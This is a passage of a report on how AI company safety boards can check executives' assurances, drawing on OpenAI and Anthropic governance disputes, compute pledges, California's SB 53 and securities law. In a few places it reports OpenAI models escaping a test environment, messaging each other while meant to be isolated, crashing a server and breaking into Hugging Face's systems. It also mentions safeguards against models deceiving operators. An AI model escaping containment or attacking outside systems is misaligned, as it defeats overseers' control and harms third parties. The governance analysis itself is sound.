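# Verifying AI lab leaders' assurances to safety boards, and the use of internal messages as evidence

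## Safety boards and why they rely on leaders' word

A safety board is any body responsible for overseeing safety at an AI company. It may be the full board of directors, a committee of that board, a trust that elects directors, or an internal panel that reviews products before release. Most of what its members know about a new model comes from the executives who want to release it. Those executives give the board, and often the public, assurances, which are statements about what the company has done, will do, or intends to do. The records that would confirm or refute an assurance are usually inside the company, held by people who work for the executive who gave it.

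Most of the public evidence on how safety boards rely on leaders' word comes from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of its own success. In November 2023 its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days. That dispute and a lawsuit by co-founder Elon Musk made public years of emails, chat messages and private notes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded by people who had left OpenAI and has an unusually designed safety board. Internal messages (anything written inside a company and not meant for publication) are often the only record of what a leader knew or meant at the time.

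### Four boards

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors may legally weigh a public purpose against profit. The nonprofit's directors fill their own vacancies, and they appoint and can remove the business's directors. The business needs their written approval to change its mission or sell material assets. But they get their information from the business's management. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and campaigners critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the business's board. Altman sits on both boards, so he helps oversee his own work as an executive.

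The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), through which the nonprofit board oversees safety. The nonprofit board chooses its members. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He is only a non-voting observer on the board of the business. The SSC can halt a release. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. The dates of the two formal requests and the reasons for them are not public.

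The deployment safety board was an internal panel that reviewed new OpenAI models before release in the period around GPT-4. Its members held their positions through management, since it was not a committee of directors, and they learned about a product from the people building it. The panel could delay a launch only if someone submitted it for review. In 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Under OpenAI's current safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group does similar work, judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

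Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences decisions about models indirectly, through a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic explained when it announced the arrangement in 2023 that its board had chosen the first trustees. Trustees have since elected their own successors for one-year terms. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who drafted the Trust's terms as outside counsel, add in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before making new appointments. They also write that trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, but the company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding an expense that manifestly exceeds the benefit. This right is generous, though it helps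 most when a trustee already knows what to ask for.

The Trust has no general veto over releases. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Sharma (2026) notes one exception in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. Both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the company's Risk Report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add little to the risk other developers already create. Sharma thinks investors should ask the company how it would settle a disagreement between management, board and Trust.

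Executives, in turn, have some checks on the Trust. The board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice for one designated seat and send the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report relaying TechCrunch. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on that committee, as Reuters noted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. One of the Trust's four seats was empty in October 2026, which left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the chief executive could break a tie under the rules in force before Anthropic's stock-market flotation. The trustees could end the even split by filling the seat. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on its structure. Its filing describes the co-founders, who hold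 50.1% of the vote on certain matters, as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission."

Outsiders could not read the Trust's rules until that filing, on 26 October 2026. Four days earlier, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, described the Trust as an opaque body with undisclosed terms.

### What the attorneys general secured

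The clearest statement of the SSC's powers comes from two state attorneys general. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have objected, and they used that power to obtain commitments from OpenAI. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI dated 27 October, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) listed largely the same commitments a day later.

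Under these agreements, the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit. It oversees and reviews how OpenAI and the companies it controls handle safety and security in developing and deploying models. It can require mitigation measures, including halting a release, even when the model falls within the risk thresholds that would otherwise permit its release. The California text adds a contract between the nonprofit and the business that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. On those matters, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

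The committee's chair may not be a director of the business, but he may attend all its board and committee meetings. He receives all the information regularly shared with its directors, plus anything further they receive on safety and security. This right is strong, but it covers only what management tells the directors. If management doesn't tell them about an incident, the chair may not hear of it either, even if he receives everything the agreements promise.

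*OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), a CalMatters article republished by Route Fifty, raised unanswered questions about the nonprofit's independence. OpenAI did not respond to a request for details of the safeguards. A year later, Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had not published the contract behind the approval right or explained how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell how far the right extends.

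The officials themselves depended on OpenAI's word. Delaware hired independent counsel and a financial adviser to analyse the deal. The California memorandum, however, ends with the Attorney General "expressly and solely relying" on information and representations that OpenAI asserted were accurate, and reserving his rights in case they were not.

### The information gap

Any company's directors know less about it than its managers do. They meet occasionally, read what management prepares for them, and have other jobs. At an AI company the gap is wider because the product changes between meetings and few directors could test it themselves. The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board has two members: Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who also runs the drug company Novartis.

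At OpenAI the SSC consists entirely of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has any staff. Under the California agreement, the business must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit board decides what is reasonable if the two sides disagree. If the SSC has no staff, this may be because it has not insisted on having them. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Those remarks do not suggest that he thought the nonprofit needed its own investigators.

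A director can still learn by accident what management leaves out. Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board, heard about the Indian release from an employee who took her aside as she left a board meeting in December 2022.

Sometimes management does not know either. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain pieced together the earlier events from OpenAI's accounts and press reports. Agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to an evaluation and advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its tests three days later. It is not public whether anyone told the SSC about any of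 this. OpenAI took about a week after the attack to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in. OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation.

So a board can be misinformed because management misreports what it knows or because management itself doesn't know the facts, and a perfectly honest chief executive prevents only the first problem.

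### Truth, completeness and sincerity

Arguments about whether a leader "can be trusted" tend to run three questions together. Was the statement true? Was it complete? Was it sincere?

Suppose an executive tells directors that the review panel has approved a new model. A director who can see the panel's records can quickly check whether this is true. It is harder to check whether the statement is complete. The panel may have approved the model on conditions that nobody has met, or approved it for one use while the company prepares to sell it for another. The statement would then be true but misleading, and the director would have to know or guess that something was missing before she could look for it. Whether the executive was sincere depends on what he believed when he spoke. If the statement was false, he may have misread an email, or he may have known that the panel had not met.

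Whether an assurance is true and whether the speaker believes it are separate questions. An executive who assured the SSC in the week after the Hugging Face attack that no OpenAI model had attacked another company would have been sincere but wrong. A promise about next year is neither true nor false when it is made. The board can ask only whether the speaker meant it and, later, whether he kept it, and a broken promise does not prove that he never meant it.

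Good faith means honestly meaning what one says and acting for the stated purpose. A board can only infer it, because it is a state of mind. Candour means telling a board what it needs to know, including what it did not ask about. Reliability is how often an executive's checkable statements turn out to be true and complete. Somebody with access to the records can measure it without judging the executive's motives. An executive can act in good faith and still be unreliable because they are too optimistic. It is also possible for a careful schemer to be reliable for years, at least on whatever the board can check.

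When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, they explained publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications". Supporting that charge does not require proof of a lie, and a single proven lie is not quite the same as a lack of consistent candour. Under the California memorandum, the Attorney General's decision not to object depends both on OpenAI's information being accurate and on OpenAI having left out no material fact. The memorandum sets no test of sincerity, and it is hard to see how a regulator could have written one.

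Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, told outsiders to judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He wrote this on joining, as a member of the SSC, so he was asking the public not to take his presence there as an assurance. The advice is sound for anyone without access to the company, but a director has to go further. Some of her decisions depend on what an executive will do next, so she needs a view of his reliability and, if she can form one, of his good faith.

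### Chronology, 2019 to 2026

- Spring and summer 2019: OpenAI negotiates a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft. Dario Amodei, then head of its safety team, recalls Altman denying that a clause in the contract existed; Altman does not remember this.
- 2020: Dario and Daniela Amodei leave OpenAI with several colleagues and found Anthropic.
- December 2022: Altman assures OpenAI's board that a safety panel has approved features of the forthcoming GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asks for the documents.
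- November 2023: The board dismisses Altman and reinstates him within five days. He later puts the criticism down to his having been too inclined to avoid conflict.
- March 2024: The law firm WilmerHale completes a review of the dismissal, and OpenAI's new board keeps Altman in his post.
- May 2024: OpenAI creates the SSC with Altman as one of its members, shortly after two leading safety researchers resign, as Fortune (2024) reported.
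- September 2024: Altman leaves the committee, a change covered by Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*.
- October 2025: The attorneys general of Delaware and California agree not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring.
- 18 May 2026: A jury finds that Musk sued OpenAI too late, and the judge dismisses his claims. Neither rules on their merits, as Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, explained.
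- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face.
- September 2026: Critics question whether the SSC has the staff and access to do its work. Christiano joins it.
- October 2026: Anthropic files to go public and discloses the Trust's terms, and a dispute begins over who there could hold back a release.

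## Putting an assurance into a form that can be checked

An executive's statement that the company "takes safety seriously" is too vague for directors to check. A director usually has to make an assurance more specific before she can check it, and how she does that depends on whether the executive is reporting a fact, making a promise or describing a motive.

### Facts, promises and motives

A report of fact is a claim about the past or present, such as "the panel approved this model" or "nobody outside the company has copied it." Records can often settle whether it is true. A dated written decision that names the participants and the version they reviewed would verify the panel's approval, while a record that the panel refused, or approved something else, would refute it. Finding no record is weaker evidence against the approval, because the panel may have agreed in conversation. But if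 the company's rules require written decisions, an unrecorded approval is itself a problem.

When an executive promises a team a set amount of computing power, a director can at first check only whether the company has begun to prepare, for instance by creating a budget line and putting a named manager in charge. On the due date, the director can check whether the team received the computing power. If the promise has no due date, the director can never show that it was broken, because the executive can always reply that delivery is still to come.

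Statements of motive are the hardest to check. If an executive says the company postponed a launch for safety, no single record can verify it. A director can ask whether something else would explain the delay, such as a shortage of chips or an unfinished product, and she can look at what the company did at other times when caution was bad for business. An email from the same week giving a commercial reason would count against the claim, though people often act for several reasons at once. It is usually more useful to ask the executive for a promise about the next launch. If safety decides launch dates, the executive should be able to name a test result that would stop it.

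### A checking procedure

The same routine works for facts and promises.

1. Write the claim down in one sentence and ask the executive to confirm it.
2. Fix the quantities and dates. "Substantial resources" becomes a number of chips, and "soon" becomes a day.
3. Name the record that must exist if the claim is true.
4. Name the person who holds that record, preferably someone who does not report to the executive making the claim.
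5. Set a date for checking, and decide who will do it.

"Safety has signed off on the new model" might then become "On 3 March the review panel approved version 2 for all paying users, without conditions." The record is the panel's written decision, which the panel's secretary holds and a director will read before the board votes on 10 March. If the executive objects to "all" or "without conditions", the board learns, before anyone opens a file, that the approval may be narrower than the original assurance suggested. If nobody can name a record, either the claim was really about a motive or the company is not keeping track.

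Executives may tell directors less if they expect every remark to be tested, and candour depends partly on people volunteering half-formed worries. So it makes sense to use the procedure only for claims that a decision depends on. For example, if a lab promises to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, the board needs to know which systems they can see and from what date.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

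In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by the company's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), contained all three kinds of assurance. It stated as fact that the company had "secured" a certain amount of compute (computing power), gave as a motive that solving the problem was critical to its mission, and promised that over the next four years it would devote to the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

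OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike announced they were leaving. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that it had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Managers had also repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it later said the real figure was between 1 and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips, and the researchers believed the company was keeping better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this.

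The shortfall looks large, but almost every word of the promise left OpenAI some room.

| Words in the pledge | What they left open | What a checkable version would fix |
|---|---|---|
| "20%" | A share of chips, of hours or of calculations; whether an old chip counts as much as a new one | A unit, such as hours on a named type of chip |
| "compute we've secured to date" | Chips in use, or also chips on order; the announcement gave no total | The total on the day of the pledge, given to the board in confidence |
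| "over the next four years" | 20% in every year, 5% a year, or very little until the last year | A minimum for each quarter |
| "dedicating" | Budgeting the compute, offering it on request, or using it | Amounts allocated and amounts used |
| "the problem of superintelligence alignment" | The new team's work, or any related work in the company | A list of projects that count |

The timing alone makes a big difference to how much compute the team was owed. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether it would get 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or 1 or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 chips in July 2023. At 20% in each year, the team should have had 20 chips running throughout, or nearly 17 chip-years by the time OpenAI closed it about ten months later. At 5% in each year, it should have had about 4 chip-years. If OpenAI's total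 had stayed at 100 chips, 1 to 2% of them would have given the team 0.8 to 1.7 chip-years, well short of either. But the pledge was a share of what OpenAI held in July 2023, and the company kept buying. If its total had averaged 300 chips over those months, the same 1 to 2% would have come to 2.5 to 5 chip-years, which might just satisfy the 5% version.

OpenAI could defend itself by pointing to the wording, which allows most of the compute to come in the fourth year. On that reading, nobody could have shown in 2024 that it had broken its word, because the four years end in July 2027. OpenAI's stated goal was to solve the problem within those same four years, and chips that arrive at the end are not much use for that, so the reading is implausible. OpenAI could also count work by other teams, since the announcement said it expected many of them to contribute.

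OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budgets, so there should have been a table of allocations and a trail of refused requests against which to test the pledge. According to Kahn's sources, Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn. In October 2023, a director could have asked for the table covering the first quarter after the pledge. Sutskever was in a good position to ask, because he sat on the board until that November.

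A version that the board could have checked, though less effective as a recruiting advertisement, might have read: "In each quarter from July 2023 to June 2027, the company will allocate to the projects on the attached list at least one fifth of the chip-hours per quarter that it had secured by 5 July 2023. The manager who keeps the compute budget will send the board the allocation and usage figures within 30 days of the end of each quarter."

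A pledge of a fixed amount of compute can become a bad idea. After Leike publicly criticised OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, responded by describing an approach based more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. That might be a good reason to spend the compute differently. If so, OpenAI could have amended the pledge openly, with a date and an explanation, so that its board could judge the reason.

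None of this shows whether OpenAI's leaders meant the promise when they made it. When Leike complained about the shortage, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. That is evidence of what one senior executive thought afterwards, but it does not establish what Altman believed in July 2023.

### What cheap talk can convey

Leike later called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI got that benefit on the day of the announcement, before it had set aside any chips. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, works out how much cheap talk can convey. In their model, one person knows something that another needs for a decision. The first sends a message, and the second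 decides. Both know how much their interests differ.

Suppose a chief executive knows how ready a model is for release, on a scale from 0 to 100, while the board considers every score equally likely. The board decides how widely to release the model, on the same scale, and wants the breadth of the release to match the model's readiness. The executive always wants the release 10 points wider than that. For each of them, the harm grows with the square of the gap between the actual release and the one they want. If the board believed exact scores, an executive whose model stood at 50 would report 60. The board would expect this and subtract 10, the executive would then add more, and the board would soon learn nothing from exact scores.

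Some information still gets through if the messages are vague enough. Suppose the executive says "not ready" for any score below 30 and "ready" for anything higher. The board cannot tell where in the range the model falls, so it picks the middle, which means a release of 15 after "not ready" and 65 after "ready". If his model scores exactly 30, he wants a release of 40, which is 25 points from both, so he does not care which message he sends. At lower scores he prefers the release that follows "not ready", and at higher scores he prefers the one that follows "ready", so he has no reason to lie. The board's typical error (the root mean square) falls from about 29 points with no message to about 18.

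"Not ready" is more useful to the board than "ready" because it narrows the score to a range of 30 points rather than 70. The board learns more when an executive says something he would rather not say.

At most two distinct messages can work here. The maximum is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, where b is the difference in interests as a fraction of the whole scale. With a gap of 10 points, b is 0.1, and the expression equals 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three. A gap of 5 points would allow three messages, and a gap of 1 point would allow seven. At 25 points or more, the board can learn nothing from what the executive says.

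Nobody can measure the gap between a real executive and a real board this precisely, and the model covers a single conversation that nobody checks afterward. But directors meet the same executive for years. If they compare his earlier statements with what happened, a lie can hurt him later, and they can learn more from what he says. The procedure includes a checking date partly for this reason.

### Commitments that cost something

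A board learns more about a leader's motives from a commitment when keeping it would not be worthwhile for an insincere leader. Suppose that the trust of staff and directors is worth 5 to any chief executive. By handing over a fifth of the company's chips for safety research, an executive who values the results loses 2, and one who does not care about the research loses 10. Only the first would hand over the chips, so the board can infer his motive from the handover. Either executive could announce a handover without losing anything, so the board learns little from an announcement alone. If trust were worth 15, both would hand over the chips, and the researchers would benefit, but the board would learn nothing about either executive's motives.

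Dario Amodei used this kind of argument in October 2026, after Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode questioned how far Anthropic's conduct matched its professed concern for safety. In a long reply, Amodei listed steps from the past year that he said had been good for safety and very costly commercially. They included supporting AI regulation in California when it was politically risky, filtering biological information aggressively, delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted and assessed the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

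This list is better evidence than a declaration of good intentions because most of its entries are acts that outsiders can confirm. Outsiders cannot as easily tell whether a company that cared less about safety would have done the same. Mowshowitz agreed that the steps involved sacrifices but thought that, in several cases, other legitimate considerations had compelled Anthropic to take them. Amodei also chose which acts to list. Calvin's own list included deals for $500 billion of compute and a revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei called the compute deals ordinary business, defended the revision as necessary flexibility and conceded that the company could have handled some other items better. The revision matters because any promise to make a sacrifice later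 is a weak signal if the company can withdraw it with little consequence before it has to make the sacrifice.

Calls for regulation raise a similar difficulty. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend an AI safety law that it had lobbied against the year before. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might partly reflect a wish to prevent a catastrophe, but that stricter rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors. A company doesn't sacrifice much by supporting a rule that would burden its rivals more than itself.

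A company can also make its statements easier to check, so that others rely less on judging its motives. Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and 58 co-authors proposed this in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They called a claim verifiable if it could turn out to be false and if people could use evidence and arguments to assess how likely it was to be true, and they treated verification as a matter of degree. They recommended ten ways of producing better evidence, such as outside audits, logs of how developers built a system, and rewards for people who find flaws. They also recommended measuring a project's compute precisely, and suggested that a laboratory try this on a single project and report what it learned. Publishing such a measure would have removed much of the ambiguity from OpenAI's pledge three years later.

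### California's false-statement rule

OpenAI asked California to extend the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as one in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can then verify the companies' claims. Employees who report serious risks have some legal protection.

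Subdivision (e) of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such a statement about whether they are following their own published safety framework. The subdivision exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances."

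The exception applies only if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable. It does not protect an executive who sincerely believed something no careful person would have believed, or one who said something plausible while knowing it was false. Requiring reasonableness as well as good faith makes the state's job easier, because the state can defeat the defence by showing what a reasonable company would have checked, without proving what anyone privately thought.

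The fine for a false statement is small. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. If an executive saw a one in ten chance of the state acting, the expected fine for a single false statement would be $100,000 at most. The penalty applies only to large developers, although the ban on false statements also covers smaller ones. A California State Assembly analysis records that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. Because the rule and the penalty fall on the company, they do not clearly apply to a chief executive who misleads his own board.

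The documents that SB 53 requires may be more useful for checking assurances. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, which gives some of its promises legal force. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. If it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the full text for five years. A director or investigator looking for the record behind a public assurance can start with these documents.

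But the companies write the frameworks themselves, and vague promises are hard to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" about serious steps like pausing development. The scores rate only the written commitments, so a low score does not prove that a company behaves badly, but it does mean that outsiders will struggle to tell whether the company has kept its word.

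### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute about SB 53 was over the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk under the framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that the framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

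OpenAI replied that it did not have to apply the safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company conceded its framework was "ambiguous" but said it required the safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the views of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The company said it was confident that it complied with the law.

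Critics disputed OpenAI's reading and its evidence. Calvin wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI published its clarification in the safety report that came out with the model.

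The timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's case. A company invites suspicion when it settles the meaning of its own promise on the day the promise becomes inconvenient, even if it always understood the promise that way. Drafts and messages from when OpenAI wrote the framework could show whether its reading has changed. The good-faith exception may not settle the matter, because it covers statements, while failing to comply with one's own framework is a separate violation for which the text has no such exception.

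The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public. By September the Midas Project was alleging at least three violations during the year. Its newer complaint, described in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), is simpler to check. In May OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, under which it would give each new model a tier from one to three for each of four types of risk, including loss of control. Anyone can read the safety reports for its next three major releases, among them GPT-6 Astra, and confirm that they contain no tiers. OpenAI may still have assigned tiers internally, and the assessments themselves would show whether it did. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied and that the Preparedness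 Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, citing laws against unfair competition and public nuisance on the front page of its complaint. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's spokesman told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). He added that the company takes the problem seriously and will keep working with the Attorney General. Under the unfair competition law, the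 state can win by showing that a statement was likely to deceive the public, without proving that anyone intended to deceive.

### Liability for securities filings

A company that sells shares to the public faces a stricter rule. Anthropic's October 2026 filing, a registration statement, comes under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933. If such a statement misstates an important fact when it takes effect, or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading, people who bought the shares can sue. They generally do not have to show that anyone meant to deceive them, or even that they read the document. The company cannot defend itself by showing that it acted in good faith. An honest mistake about how Anthropic tests its models could cost it money under Section 11, while SB 53 would excuse the same mistake if it was reasonable.

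The law also treats facts, promises and motives differently here. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to elect directors is a fact, and buyers could sue if the filing misstated it. A forecast is not false just because it fails, and courts are reluctant to impose liability for one that came with specific warnings. The filing's praise of the co-founders as stewards of the mission is closer to an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can lead to liability if the speaker did not really hold it or left out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would need. Praise this general would still be very hard to challenge.

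Section 11 protects investors, so it covers safety claims only where safety matters to them. An omission counts if a reasonable investor would have thought the missing fact important, and buyers can recover only for a fall in the value of their shares. The company can reduce the damages by proving that the fall had some other cause. Even if a model was very dangerous, a false assurance about its safety that never affected the share price would therefore cost the company little or nothing under this rule.

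The rule's most useful effect may be on directors. Buyers can sue every director individually, along with the executives who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares. A director can escape liability for most of the statement by showing that she investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe it was true. Relying on the chief executive's word is unlikely to be enough, so she has a personal reason to ask for the records behind his claims.

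## Checking an assurance against the company's records

In December 2022, an OpenAI director asked for the records behind one of Sam Altman's assurances, and what she learned became part of the board's case against him.

### Toner's request

While OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4, which came out the following March, Altman told the directors at a board meeting that a safety panel had approved several of the model's features. OpenAI ran the panel jointly with Microsoft, and it was either the deployment safety board or its immediate predecessor. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, refers to three "somewhat controversial" features.

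Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher on the board, asked for the documentation and learned that the panel had approved only one of the three features. It had not approved fine-tuning, which lets customers retrain a model on their own examples, or a version of the model that worked as a personal assistant. These were the two most contested features and the ones that most needed a review, because customers can weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and an assistant may act for its user as well as answer questions. The board could learn very little about either risk from the approval of the third feature.

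Toner could check this assurance because it described a past decision by a named body about a short list of features. She could also ask for the papers without accusing anyone. If she had asked Altman whether he was sure, he might have sincerely said yes.

The answer showed that the statement was wrong, but not why. Altman may have known that two approvals were missing, he may have heard from a colleague that the panel had finished, or he may have thought one approval covered the whole package. California Insider reported that at the 2026 trial he said of his dealings with the directors, "I was not trying to deceive the board", and that he regretted what he called misunderstandings. The natural follow-up in 2022 would have been to ask who told him the features had approval, and to see that message. It is not public whether anyone did.

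If nobody had asked for the documents, the directors would have kept believing that the panel had cleared all three features. The panel might still have reviewed the other two before launch, so nothing dangerous might have reached the public. But the directors would have had no reason to insist on a review or to doubt the next approval Altman reported. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. After one failed check, a board should go back over the other approvals it has taken on trust, because it can't tell from a single error how common errors are.

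### The India test

A request like Toner's could not have uncovered the other lapse directors learned of that day. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before the panel reviewed it. Tasha McCauley found out only when an employee took her aside and asked if she knew about "the breach".

There was no assurance to check. A director would have had to know about the India test to ask for the panel's approval of it. Asking for every decision the panel had made would not have revealed the test, because the panel had made no decision about India and its file would have looked complete. The evidence was in Microsoft's systems and in public. *Beta Busted*, published by Futurism, reports that some Indian testers were complaining about the chatbot on Microsoft's own question-and-answer forum by late November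 2022.

A director could have asked a broader and better question, whether anyone had used an unreleased model outside the company without a review. Even then, someone might have given her a wrong answer in good faith. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the Indian test to the New York Times. Microsoft's spokesman told Roose (2024), who wrote the article, that the test had not used any OpenAI model. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* cited the denial when it told readers not to expect jaw-dropping allegations. Microsoft then reversed itself. "After more research", the spokesman said, the company had found that its search engine, Bing, ran a small test that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later. If Microsoft could get this wrong about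 its own product a year and a half afterwards, an OpenAI executive who relied on Microsoft in 2022 could have passed the same mistake to the board.

The test itself was probably not very dangerous. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that the model did not present a huge risk, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. But she also said the company needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. Kokotajlo gave a more troubling account, saying that the safety board did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely after it learned of the tests from reports of Bing behaving strangely.

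A month earlier, the board had missed a much more visible event, the launch of ChatGPT. Toner said the directors learned of it on Twitter, Fortune reported. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and its managers may not have thought of it as a matter for the board.

Directors can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what management must report without being asked. The list might include any use of an unreleased model outside the company, any new public product and any breach of the review rules, each with a deadline. Every quarter, the chief executive would sign a statement that no such events had occurred other than those it listed. Any omission would make the statement false, and a director could check it. Having to sign would also give the executive a reason to ask his own staff and Microsoft first.

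### A clause in the Microsoft contract

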